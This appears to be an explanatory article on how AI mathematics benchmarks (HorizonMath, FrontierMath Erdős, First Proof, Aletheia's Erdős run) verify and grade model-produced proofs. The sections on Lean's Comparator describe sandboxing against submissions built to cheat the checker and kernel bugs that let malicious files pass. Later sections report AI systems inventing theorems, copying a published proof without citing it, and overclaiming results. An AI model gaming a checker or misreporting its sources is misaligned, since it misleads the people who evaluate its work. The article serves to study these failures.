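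GPT-5.6 Sol Max has the highest score, solving 13 of 113 problems (11.5%) with one attempt at each. But seven of the 13 are calibration problems that people had already solved. It solved 6 of the 103 open problems, just under 6%. GPT-5.4 Pro solved three of the same six. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight models solved none. Four of the six solutions are closed forms and two are improved records. None came from the hardest level, reserved for problems whose solution would be a major breakthrough.

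A new record can be hard to interpret. In one of the problems where the record improved, the task is to slide 128 thin triangles over one another so that together they cover as little area as possible. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to evolve programs, had reached an area of 0.1148. GPT-5.4 Pro reduced it to 0.1091 by writing a program that starts from a few sensible arrangements and repeatedly nudges the triangles. HorizonMath is supposed to exclude problems that ordinary numerical optimization can solve. Here, optimization from a good starting point was apparently enough to improve on the old record, so that record was probably easier to beat than it seemed.

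### What a program cannot check

The biggest limitation is that the answer to most open problems isn't an object that a program can check. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among the results (21%), and most of the rest are general proofs. This share is only a rough guide to how many of the problems would suit a verifier, since some counterexamples need a long proof and some general proofs rest on a construction that a program could test. But Adamczewski and Bloom also say that the vast majority of open problems have no generator–verifier gap.

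When Epoch AI launched the list, it warned that AI might turn out to be unusually good at the kind of problem a program can check, in which case progress on the list would be weak evidence of ability in the rest of mathematics. Asking for an algorithm instead of a single object, as in the hypergraph problem, somewhat widens the range of problems a program can check. Epoch AI also considered requiring proofs in Lean, but it wanted to include problems that are hard to state in Lean and to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at formalization. Wang and colleagues would like to add Lean problems to HorizonMath later.

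A second limitation is that an answer can pass a check without being proved. A formula that matches 20 digits is very likely correct, but Wang and colleagues call it a strong conjecture until someone proves it. Some of Epoch AI's verifiers have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Littlewood Polynomials with Large Normalized Mahler Measure* requires an infinite family of polynomials with coefficients of 1 and −1 whose normalized Mahler measure is above 0.97, where the record is 0.954. The verifier tests a finite sample from the family, with some rounding error. Epoch AI says it tunes such verifiers so that an accepted answer is almost certainly interesting, even if it isn't a complete solution. That seems reasonable for a list meant to detect notable results, provided that mathematicians then examine them.

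The verifiers can also be wrong. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One was about surfaces with many singularities, and the other was the knot problem from the top tier. A verifier that rejects correct answers makes AI look worse than it is, and people may not notice because a wrongly rejected answer looks like any other failure. Wrongly accepted answers are easier to catch because a mathematician examines every answer the verifier accepts.

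Finally, the object may not exist. Epoch AI's *Dense Polynomials Whose Squares Are Sparse* asks for a polynomial with no zero coefficients whose square has very few non-zero ones, and according to the prompt, it is unknown whether one exists. The difference problem in HorizonMath has a similar risk. Seven rows of six numbers produce 105 differences, all of which must be distinct, so the largest number can't be below 105. Nobody knows whether it can be between 105 and 111.

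Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of its problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that a verifier could accept. On a list of 50, that would be 5 to 20 problems, so a perfect system might solve only 30. Epoch AI leaves out problems that mathematicians agree have no solution. If someone proves that an object does not exist, Epoch AI will not judge the proof itself but will update the list once other mathematicians accept it. A model that correctly shows a task to be impossible therefore gets no credit from the verifier, whereas a test in Lean can accept a proof of the negation.

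## What does a formal proof checker settle, and how do models score under one?

In FrontierMath Erdős, a model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom check submissions with Comparator, a program from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Its developers designed it to check proofs whose writers may be trying to cheat.

### From a submitted file to a verdict

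Comparator starts from two files. The tester writes one, which states the theorem and has a placeholder for the proof. The model writes the other, which must state the same theorem and prove it. For the toy conjecture about differences, the tester's file could state that the conjecture is false. The model's file would repeat this statement and give the argument for k = 5.

According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator* first compiles each file in a sandbox, where running code can change almost nothing on the rest of the computer. A Lean file can contain code that runs during compilation, and without the sandbox that code could tamper with the checking. Comparator then checks that the two theorems are identical, along with every definition they depend on. Otherwise a submission could keep the wording of a conjecture about prime numbers but redefine "prime" to make it easy.

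The next check concerns axioms, the assumptions a proof may use without proving them. Adamczewski and Bloom allow only Lean's three standard ones. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof treat related objects as equal, like 1 and 13 on a clock. The third lets a proof pick a member of any non-empty collection, even without a rule for choosing it. Comparator rejects any file that relies on another axiom, which catches submissions that assume the conjecture or leave a gap in the proof.

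Finally, Comparator runs the whole submission through the kernel without relying on the earlier compilation. If the file passes, the tester knows that it proves the intended formal statement, uses only the permitted axioms, and contains no step that the kernel rejects.

Epoch AI also keeps the model and the checker in separate containers without internet access. The model can alter its own copy of Lean or Mathlib, but only the text of its proof reaches the checker.

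These precautions go well beyond everyday practice. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user. For honest proofs, the tick marks in a Lean user's editor are usually enough. But the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category and recommends Comparator as the "gold standard" for high-risk cases. This caution seems sensible for a benchmark, since a model that tries thousands of ways to get a file accepted could exploit a weakness even if nobody intended it to.

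### What the tester still has to trust

A verdict from Comparator depends on the kernel, Comparator itself, the sandbox, and the operating system and hardware they run on. It also depends on the person who wrote the statement.

The kernel is small, but it has had serious bugs. On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, even a false one, unless the tester used Comparator (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*). Six days later they fixed another that Ramana Kumar had found. This one worked even through Comparator (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*).

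One defence is to check each proof with a second kernel written by different people. Comparator can use one called nanoda, which did not have Kumar's bug. But nanoda had a separate bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs. The developers recommended updating both programs. A public test, Lean's Kernel Arena, now also runs independent checkers on valid proofs and on invalid ones that they should reject.

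The two bugs probably shouldn't worry a reader of benchmark scores very much. Both required a program that deliberately exploited them, and an ordinary mathematical mistake would be very unlikely to trigger either one. Epoch AI says that Lean surely has bugs, but it expects false acceptances to be exceedingly rare and fairly easy to recognise. Bloom has also written informal accounts of the proofs that Comparator accepted in Epoch AI's first runs, which he could not have done for a file that had merely fooled the kernel, because it would contain no argument to explain.

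### The 68 conjectures and the rules

The 68 conjectures make up about a tenth of the unsolved problems on Bloom's site. He required that a human solution to each merit a paper in a high-level journal, but set no target number or upper limit on difficulty. He included many, but not all, of the problems for which Erdős had offered large prizes. When a problem contained several questions, he chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. He calls the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement".

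Some of the conjectures are easy to state. One is that only finitely many powers of 2 can be written in base 3 without the digit 2. For example, 4 is 11 in base 3, and 256 is 100111. Another, the Erdős–Straus conjecture, is that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with numerator 1. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20.

Fifty of the Lean statements come from Formal Conjectures. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that each matched the original problem.

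The 68 conjectures correspond to only 65 problems, mostly because of the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours one needs to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Adamczewski and Bloom needed statements that a model could prove or disprove, so they made three conjectures, one for each number. Proving any one of them would disprove the other two, so a single theorem could be worth three of the 68 points.

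A good reason to avoid questions with a blank for the model to fill in is that a valid proof may not answer them. In an example from Lean's documentation, the tester asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, expecting "true" or "false". A submission can instead fill the blank with the hypothesis and prove that it is equivalent to itself. The kernel would accept this proof, so a person or another program would have to catch the problem.

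Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can run commands, edit files, delegate work to copies of itself, keep notes and check how much of its budget remains. It also has Lean with Mathlib, Python and the algebra program SageMath. In place of the internet, Epoch AI supplies an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, so a model can look up older results but not work from the recent period in which AI has been solving open problems.

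### The scores

In the first results, from September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. Astra disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247.

A gap of two to zero is small. If two equally good models solved two conjectures between them, the same model would solve both about half the time. Epoch AI's additional attempts are better evidence that Astra was ahead. Counting the benchmark run, Astra resolved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, at no more than $300 per resolution. The four other models failed at both problems, though they had only one attempt at each.

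Astra's score also reflects a correction to its costs. OpenAI had not published the model's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the harness calculated costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The actual prices were about twice as high, and attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and counted only resolutions that came to $300 or less. This excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1, a question from 1931 about sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Including it would have raised the score from 3% to 4%.

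The failed attempts needed no correction, because an attempt that fails with a larger budget would also have failed if Epoch AI had stopped it earlier. But the model's budget tool was wrong, showing about $160 spent and $140 remaining when the model had spent $300. The model might have worked differently if the tool had shown that money was running out, so it is uncertain whether it could have solved problem 1 for $300.

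Under the intended limit, counting each failure as $300, Astra's two resolutions would have cost about $10,000 each. Epoch AI paid more because of the pricing mistake. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that $10,000 may be a modest price for solving an important open problem. But this is an average over a list on which most attempts failed, so someone who cares about one particular problem may spend the money and get no solution.

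The number of solved problems has risen a great deal since then, reaching 17 of 68 (25%) on 29 October. That count is not any one model's score, because Epoch AI's results page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark includes every problem that anyone has solved, with or without AI. The page separates solutions from official benchmark runs, solutions from Epoch AI's additional attempts (which had larger budgets or different agents), and outside solutions, many of them from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. By 1 September, Astra had resolved five of the 17 in Epoch AI's own attempts, two within the benchmark's rules and three outside them.

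At the end of October, none of the models Epoch AI had evaluated had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, and all 17 solutions came after that. For a model with a later cutoff, Epoch AI might have to drop all 17 problems. That would leave 51 conjectures, and Astra's score on them from the benchmark run would be zero, because both of its successes are among the 17. The shorter list would probably also be harder, since recent attempts have solved none of the problems on it.

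### Problem 74: graphs that almost need only two colours

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines called edges. Colouring a graph means giving each point a colour so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. The chromatic number is the fewest colours a graph needs. A graph that needs at most two is bipartite.

A ring of four points is bipartite because two colours can alternate around it, but a ring of five is not, since the fifth point has one neighbour of each colour. A graph is bipartite exactly when it contains no ring with an odd number of points. Deleting one edge from the ring of five leaves a chain, which is bipartite. The minimum number of edges one has to delete to make a graph bipartite therefore measures how far it is from being so.

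Problem 74 concerns infinite graphs that are very close to bipartite. For any n points and the edges between them, deleting at most f(n) of those edges must be enough to make that piece bipartite, where f(n) grows without limit but possibly extremely slowly. A graph made of separate triangles fails this test if f grows slowly, because 1,000 triangles have 3,000 points and require 1,000 deletions.

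In 1982 Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi asked whether, however slowly f grows, some graph of this kind has an infinite chromatic number, so that no finite number of colours is enough. They suspected it does. *Almost-bipartite graphs with infinite chromatic number*, a page on a website about Erdős's graph problems, gives the prize as $250. Vojtěch Rödl proved that such a graph exists when f(n) is a fixed fraction of n, such as n/1,000, but at the start of 2026 the question was still open even when f(n) is the square root of n.

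Astra proved that the answer is no. If f grows slowly enough, every graph that meets the condition needs at most three colours. The proof uses no advanced techniques.

1. It is enough to consider finite graphs. By a known theorem, three colours are enough for an infinite graph if they are enough for each of its finite pieces.
2. Delete a few edges to destroy the shortest odd rings, then a few more to destroy somewhat longer ones, and continue. A ring cannot have more points than the graph, so eventually no odd rings remain and two colours are enough.
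3. Put the deleted edges back, one batch at a time, starting with the last. A restored edge may join two points of the same colour, and the third colour is used to repair these clashes. Each batch is small, so the proof can control where the third colour appears and never needs a fourth.

The Lean proof shows only that some sufficiently slow-growing f exists, which is enough for a disproof. Adamczewski and Bloom think, from reading the argument, that it works when f(n) is around log n / log log n. Ignoring constant factors, this allows about five deletions in a piece with a million points. The disproof does not cover faster-growing functions such as the square root of n.

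Comparator gives no extra credit for a stronger result either. Problem 126 concerns how many different primes must divide at least one of the pairwise sums of n different whole numbers. For 1, 3 and 5, the sums are 4, 6 and 8, and the only primes that divide any of them are 2 and 3. Erdős had asked for a proof that the number of primes grows faster than log n. Over several attempts, Astra found three proofs, which give growth of at least n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). The last result is much stronger than the others, but any of the three would earn the same single point.

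### When the statement is wrong

Comparator cannot detect a misformalization, a formal statement that does not mean what the mathematician intended. Such mistakes often come from Lean's conventions. For example, division in Lean's natural number type rounds down, so 4/5 is 0.

Suppose someone carelessly states the Erdős–Straus conjecture with this kind of division. For any n above 4, 4/n becomes 0, and so do 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the equation reduces to 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. For n = 3 and n = 4, the left side is 1, and the fractions 1/1, 1/2 and 1/3 give 1 + 0 + 0. A model could prove this version in a few lines, and Comparator would correctly accept the proof, but the real conjecture would still be open.

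Problem 74 has a similar trap. Its statement in Google DeepMind's repository uses the largest number of deletions that any n-point piece needs to become bipartite. When a set of whole numbers has no largest member, Lean returns 0 as its maximum, which here would make every graph look bipartite. The repository's notes rule this out. A largest number always exists here because a piece with n points has at most n(n − 1)/2 edges, and deleting all of them makes it bipartite.

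Sometimes a problem's original wording is ambiguous. Problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus disproved part of the problem under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. All three may be faithful translations of the English sentence, so someone has to decide which one counts as the problem.

Epoch AI acknowledged in September that its staff were not Lean experts and that the 18 new statements might contain errors, and said it was looking for further expert review. The results provide some reassurance, because a mistake as simple as the rounding one would make a conjecture very easy to prove or disprove, and five models found no such shortcut in a total of 340 attempts. This is much weaker evidence against subtler mistakes that change a conjecture's meaning but leave it just as hard.

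### Correct mathematics that scores zero

A model can also find a correct proof and fail to write it in Lean. A paper can cite a known theorem in one line, but if the theorem is not in Mathlib, the model must first prove it in Lean from more basic results. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages. According to Epoch AI, the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed a deep result that Mathlib lacked.

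That is an extreme case, but writing a proof in Lean often seems to cost more than finding it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimated an average of $110 for solving a problem and $940 for formalizing a solution, leaving out a few outliers. These figures are very uncertain because AI companies publish little of the data needed. The averages also cover different sets of problems, nine for solving and 49 for formalizing. Still, if formalization usually costs hundreds of dollars, a $300 limit will exclude some proofs that a model could have written in ordinary prose. Both of Astra's successes in the benchmark run had elementary arguments, as one would expect if proofs that rely on many earlier theorems tend to exceed the budget.

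The ban on additional axioms could also make a correct proof too slow to check if the proof depends on a very large computation. Lean can run a long calculation as compiled code, which may be far faster than having the kernel work through it. But the proof must then assume that Lean's compiler is correct, which Comparator does not permit.

The benchmark counts other useful results as failures because they neither prove nor disprove the conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom give the example of showing that a conjecture implies the famously hard Collatz conjecture. Collatz says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Mathematicians would often accept such an implication as the final result on the original conjecture for the time being, since proving that conjecture would also prove Collatz.

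Some of the conjectures may be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case no model could submit a valid proof or disproof. Adamczewski and Bloom mention this possibility for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, whose answer might depend on the choice of axioms. They do not estimate how many of the 68 conjectures might be independent, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

Once Comparator has accepted a proof, mathematicians still have to work out what the idea was, whether it is new and where else it might apply. Adamczewski and Bloom wrote in September that people had not yet properly "digested" Astra's proofs. To understand the disproof of problem 1, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. *The Erdős–Sós Conjecture* (2026) is an illustrated explanation of Astra's proof of problem 548, one of the three problems Astra resolved outside the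 benchmark's rules. The proof counts orderings of a graph's points in two ways. Mathematicians have already applied this method to related questions about hypergraphs and about graphs whose edges have directions, again with proofs they attribute to Astra.

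## What happens when mathematicians grade the proofs?

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and leave the routine steps to the reader, so a written proof is much shorter than a Lean proof. But only someone who knows the field can tell whether "by standard arguments" replaces a page of familiar work or the only hard part of the problem.

In February 2026, Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent that had worked through Bloom's list, produced a proof with a gap that a non-specialist could easily miss. If a symmetry swaps the members of a finite set in pairs and leaves none in place, the set must have an even number of members. The proof used a similar rule for the Euler characteristic, a number that extends counting to geometric shapes. This rule needs extra conditions, which the proof never established. A reader who had met the rule only in simple cases would probably have accepted the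 proof.

Referees also judge novelty, exposition and attribution (whether a proof credits the work it builds on), and a formal proof checker covers none of these.

### First Proof's open trial

The best-documented attempt to grade AI proofs this way is First Proof, the project in which mathematicians contribute questions they have solved but not yet published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first ten questions in *First Proof* on 5 February and published their own proofs, each at most five pages long, when the deadline passed on 13 February. They asked for proofs that met the usual standards of the mathematical literature, with no mathematical ideas from humans. Anyone could enter with any system, and nobody verified that the AI had worked alone. The organisers did not grade the entries and left participants to discuss them on a public forum.

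OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten First Proof problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it says at least five of the proofs (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) have a high chance of being correct. It had also believed its proof for problem 2 was correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and picked the best of a few attempts. The model was also still in training. An early version solved problems 9 and 10, and later versions solved the others. Without this help, a single run of one version might well have produced fewer than five proofs.

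*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind pasted the questions unchanged into two versions of Aletheia and kept people out of the process until the proofs were finished. Both versions offered proofs for the same six problems (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10) and returned nothing usable for the other four. The team then asked academic mathematicians, some partly affiliated with Google, to assess the proofs. For each of the six problems, a majority of the assessors accepted at least one proof.

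Neither version alone produced six acceptable proofs. One produced four and the other five. The failed proofs included the Euler characteristic argument and one that used an outdated meaning of a technical term. The team chose which of the two proofs to put forward for each problem, and it acknowledges using its own expertise to choose.

OpenAI's five claimed solutions and Google DeepMind's six don't show which system was better, because the companies allowed different amounts of human help and judged their own entries by different standards. If both companies judged correctly, together they solved eight of the ten problems within about nine days. Scientific American reported that the companies' internal efforts vastly outperformed public models.

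According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some of the submitted solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it could be hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done. For the next batch, the organisers decided to run the systems themselves and pay for proper refereeing.

### The second batch

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more controlled test, which ran from March to June. Each of the ten problems had an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages, which another expert had checked. The contributors also recorded beforehand what was new in their proof and how long it took.

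Before the final selection, contributors tried their problems on several public models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a 30-minute limit. The organisers dropped two problems whose answers followed quickly from published work. No model solved any of the remaining ten. The list is therefore probably somewhat harder for AI than a random sample of small results from mathematicians' current research.

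The organisers accepted only public models and scaffolds built on them, which ruled out Aletheia and the companies' unreleased models. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with one prompt per problem and three academic scaffolds: ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus University), the UCLA Moonshot Harness, and Momus (Princeton). Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

Thirty specialists, three for each problem, then met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them refereed each submission, which was labeled with a random animal name so that they did not know which system had written it. They rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. An editorial board combined their reports into one decision, and the top two ratings counted as a pass. A proof with a gap could still pass if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix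 it without the fix needing review. A correct, comprehensible proof passed no matter how bad its writing or citations were.

| System | Main base model | Problems passed | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | (no scaffold) | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $117 |
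| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 1 | $1,014 |

The editors passed 17 of the 39 submissions, five of them as essentially flawless. They rated three as needing major revisions and rejected the other 19.

There were 39 submissions instead of 40 because errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6. The organisers think it would plausibly have solved that problem, since its base model did so on its own. They seem to have given it credit for the problem later, because they announced in October that ProofCouncil's score of nine was two more than in the previous batch. Momus's developers reported that timeouts or similar errors had corrupted at least four of its calls to the model, so its score of one may understate what the scaffold could do.

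The Nature news article *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) ranks the UCLA system above ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but the editors' decisions give that order little support. The two systems passed on the same five problems, and ChatGPT had one more proof rated essentially flawless.

Seven problems had at least one passing solution. All four systems passed on problem 7, which asks whether a certain space is always contractible, meaning that one can shrink it continuously to a point. Each system found a counterexample. The contributors also found one as soon as they looked, but they had first spent two or three hours trying to prove part of the statement.

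No system passed on problems 4, 8 or 10, although referees thought at least one submission for each of problems 8 and 10 might be repairable with substantial work. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that it was unclear whether the unsolved problems were harder than the others, but she thought they tended to be further from anything in the literature.

The contributors' estimates support her doubt about difficulty. How long a problem took its human solver is evidently a poor guide to whether an AI system will solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four or five months of serious effort into the work that led to problem 6, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Larry Guth spent a third of his working time on problem 4 for about two weeks, and no system made substantial progress on it.

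### Answers that differed from the known one

Referees were especially useful when an AI system did something the contributors had not done. Problem 5 is about an equation for heat in a rod with random noise and an extra push whenever the temperature is exactly zero. The problem is to determine whether its solutions can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The push is so abrupt that the usual methods fail. The contributors took four or five weeks to solve the problem, using a method that compares solutions in the distant future.

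ProofCouncil took a different route, treating the push as a small disturbance to a simpler equation whose long-run pattern mathematicians already know. Its proof then shows that anything with no chance of happening in that pattern also has no chance in the disturbed equation, even after a finite time. This implies that the disturbed equation has at most one long-run pattern. The intermediate result is somewhat stronger than the contributors' own, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

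Problem 9 has more than one right answer. It asks for a combinatorial interpretation of certain numbers, meaning a description of a collection of objects they count. ProofCouncil, the UCLA system and ChatGPT each gave a different description, and none matched the contributors'. The referees accepted all three and liked ProofCouncil's best, finding it simpler than the human one but a little more contrived. The question would be hard to state in Lean because someone has to decide what counts as an interpretation.

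Problem 3 required even more judgement, because nobody knows the full answer. Suppose we have some weights that add up to 1, and we keep each one independently with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which the kept weights add up to p or more with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. With two weights of ½ and p = 0.6, we reach 0.6 only by keeping both, which happens with probability 0.36, so 0.6 is not one of these values.

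The contributors had proved the claim for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using a connection to a conjecture almost 40 years old. They suspected that it holds up to ⅓, but thought that proving this might be extremely hard. ProofCouncil missed the connection, but it proved the claim when p is 1/k, or 2/k with k at least 6, and showed that the claim fails for every p between ⅓ and 1 except ½. The referees judged this correct and new, and passed it.

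ChatGPT and the UCLA system both claimed to have settled the whole range up to ⅓, but the editors rejected both proofs. Both were wrong and scored nothing, while a cautious partial answer scored a point. Each proof relied on two supporting results that did not appear in the papers it cited for them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's supporting results, and noted that a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's would already settle another open conjecture.

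### Missing credit and invented theorems

The systems did much worse on attribution than on correctness. Problem 2 is a variant of a question about how short a paper Möbius band can be, which Richard Schwartz had answered in an article published in 2025. ProofCouncil, the UCLA system and ChatGPT all solved it by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil's solution followed parts of the article line by line and reused Schwartz's labels, but didn't cite it. The UCLA system's solution cited two older articles on the subject but not Schwartz's. One referee, evidently Schwartz, called this omission "pretty shocking".

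Under First Proof's rules these solutions still passed, because the mathematics was right. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's version immediately. If attribution had counted, ProofCouncil would have scored at most five. The more lenient rule makes sense for measuring whether AI can find proofs, but a pass does not mean that a journal would publish the submission as it stands.

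Some submissions had the opposite problem and cited results that did not exist. ChatGPT's solution to problem 4 cited a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, which made the rest of the proof trivial. The error in ChatGPT's solution to problem 5 was subtler. It cited a real result as holding everywhere when the result holds only "almost everywhere". That small change removed the main difficulty, and the editors noted that a non-specialist would have had trouble finding the error.

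The referees repeatedly reported that the AI solutions, as in these cases, treated routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. A Lean proof could not have used Guth's nonexistent theorem, because the kernel would have required a proof of it. But Lean would have accepted the adapted Möbius argument with no mention of Schwartz.

### What newer models have overtaken

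The scores from the second batch are already out of date. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine of ten new problems and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved seven without a scaffold. Each new problem was solved by at least one system, whereas three problems in June went unsolved.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists three other entrants. MerLean, a scaffold built on OpenAI models, solved four problems. Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three, and Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and could give a wrong proof a negative score. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the correctness scale as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. Siege scored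 zero on each of the five problems for which it submitted nothing, and solved three of the five it attempted.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement since June comes from better models. The problems were different, their human proofs could be up to 12 pages instead of eight, and an easier list could well explain a change of two problems out of ten. But the results in Lean also suggest real progress, since GPT-6 Astra resolved Erdős conjectures that older models had failed on.

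Writing and citation still lag behind correctness. First Proof reports that the leading models credit earlier work much better than they used to, but referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. Nine of ProofCouncil's ten solutions were correct, but a third received negative average scores for exposition.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

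First Proof's referees could read every submission because there were only a few dozen. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. They could not read that many answers, so they first had the agent check its own work and discard most of them.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that passed the automatic check | 212 |
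| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new, in the January 2026 version of the paper | 5 |

The 12 answers excluded after the automatic check were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the remaining 200, 137 (68.5%) had fundamental flaws, even though they had passed Aletheia's own checks.

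Another 50 proofs were valid but did not address the intended problem. Sometimes the statement on the site, or in Erdős's own paper, contained an error that made the problem too easy. More often, a technical term had several accepted meanings and Aletheia used one that Erdős had not intended. The site explains its conventions, but the team had not given them to Aletheia. A better prompt might therefore have prevented some of these 50 failures without any improvement in the model's mathematical ability.

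Eight of the 13 meaningful answers were to problems that already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia identified the published solution for five of these and seems to have worked out the other three independently. The remaining five answers were apparently new. Two were complete solutions (to problems 652 and 1051), and three were partial solutions to problems with several parts. The team's experts thought that none of the five would merit a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

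Aletheia produced complete and apparently new solutions to 2 of 700 Erdős problems, or 0.3%. A broader count gives 13, or 1.9%, but Jiang and colleagues object to treating this as a proof-success rate because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and the 700 were open only according to the site's labels. The 0.3% figure is closer to what most people mean by solving an open problem, though its denominator is uncertain because it depends on the same labels.

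Any rate based on the 700 is also hard to interpret because nobody on the team systematically read the 488 answers that failed the automatic check, so the number of correct proofs among them is unknown. The figures are a better measure of the work involved in using such a system. People had to deal with about 16 candidates for every meaningful answer, and about 42 for every new result.

Aletheia's answers were much more reliable two months later. In the first batch of First Proof, its two versions produced 12 proofs between them, and a majority of assessors accepted nine (75%). Of the 200 Erdős answers, only 63 (31.5%) were even technically correct. Feng and colleagues had improved both the models and the scaffold, but the comparison favors the newer versions because First Proof's questions all had known solutions and specialists had worded them carefully.

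Other systems have since gone well beyond the December results. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine Erdős statements in Lean. By September, GPT-6 Astra had resolved five of Bloom's 68 much harder conjectures.

### Disagreement between referees

Experts can agree about every step of a proof and still disagree about whether to accept it. The clearest case is a problem about smoothing the corners and edges of a surface, Problem 8 in the first batch of First Proof. Three outside specialists accepted Aletheia's proof. A mathematician at Google then expressed reservations, so the team asked for more opinions and ended up with seven, five in favour and two against.

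None of the seven assessors found an error. Most thought parts of the argument were sketchy, and the seven disagreed about whether it was "publishable after minor revisions", the team's definition of correct. Had the team stopped after the first three specialists, the verdict would have looked unanimous. A random three of the seven would have a one in seven chance of including both assessors who objected, which would turn a majority acceptance into a majority rejection.

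The second batch used only two or three referees per submission, so its borderline decisions could be similarly fragile. The rule about whether a correction would need another review probably helped, because that question is more definite than whether a proof is publishable. The disagreements the editors describe also didn't affect the scores. On problem 1, for example, referees split between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" for ProofCouncil's proof, and both ratings counted as a pass. On problem 8, they debated whether to reject its proof or ask for major revisions, but it would have failed either way.

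That second debate took up a lot of the referees' time. ProofCouncil's proof of problem 8 depended on a fact that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and tried to work out how to prove it, but concluded that this would take substantial work. A nearly correct proof can therefore take longer to grade than an obviously bad one, and better AI systems may well produce more nearly correct proofs.

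### The cost of reading

According to the schedule of the second batch, thirty referees spent two days on 39 submissions, or roughly one and a half days of specialist time per submission. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its proofs for an average of about $12. Even if the referees were paid modestly, checking these proofs must have cost far more than generating them.

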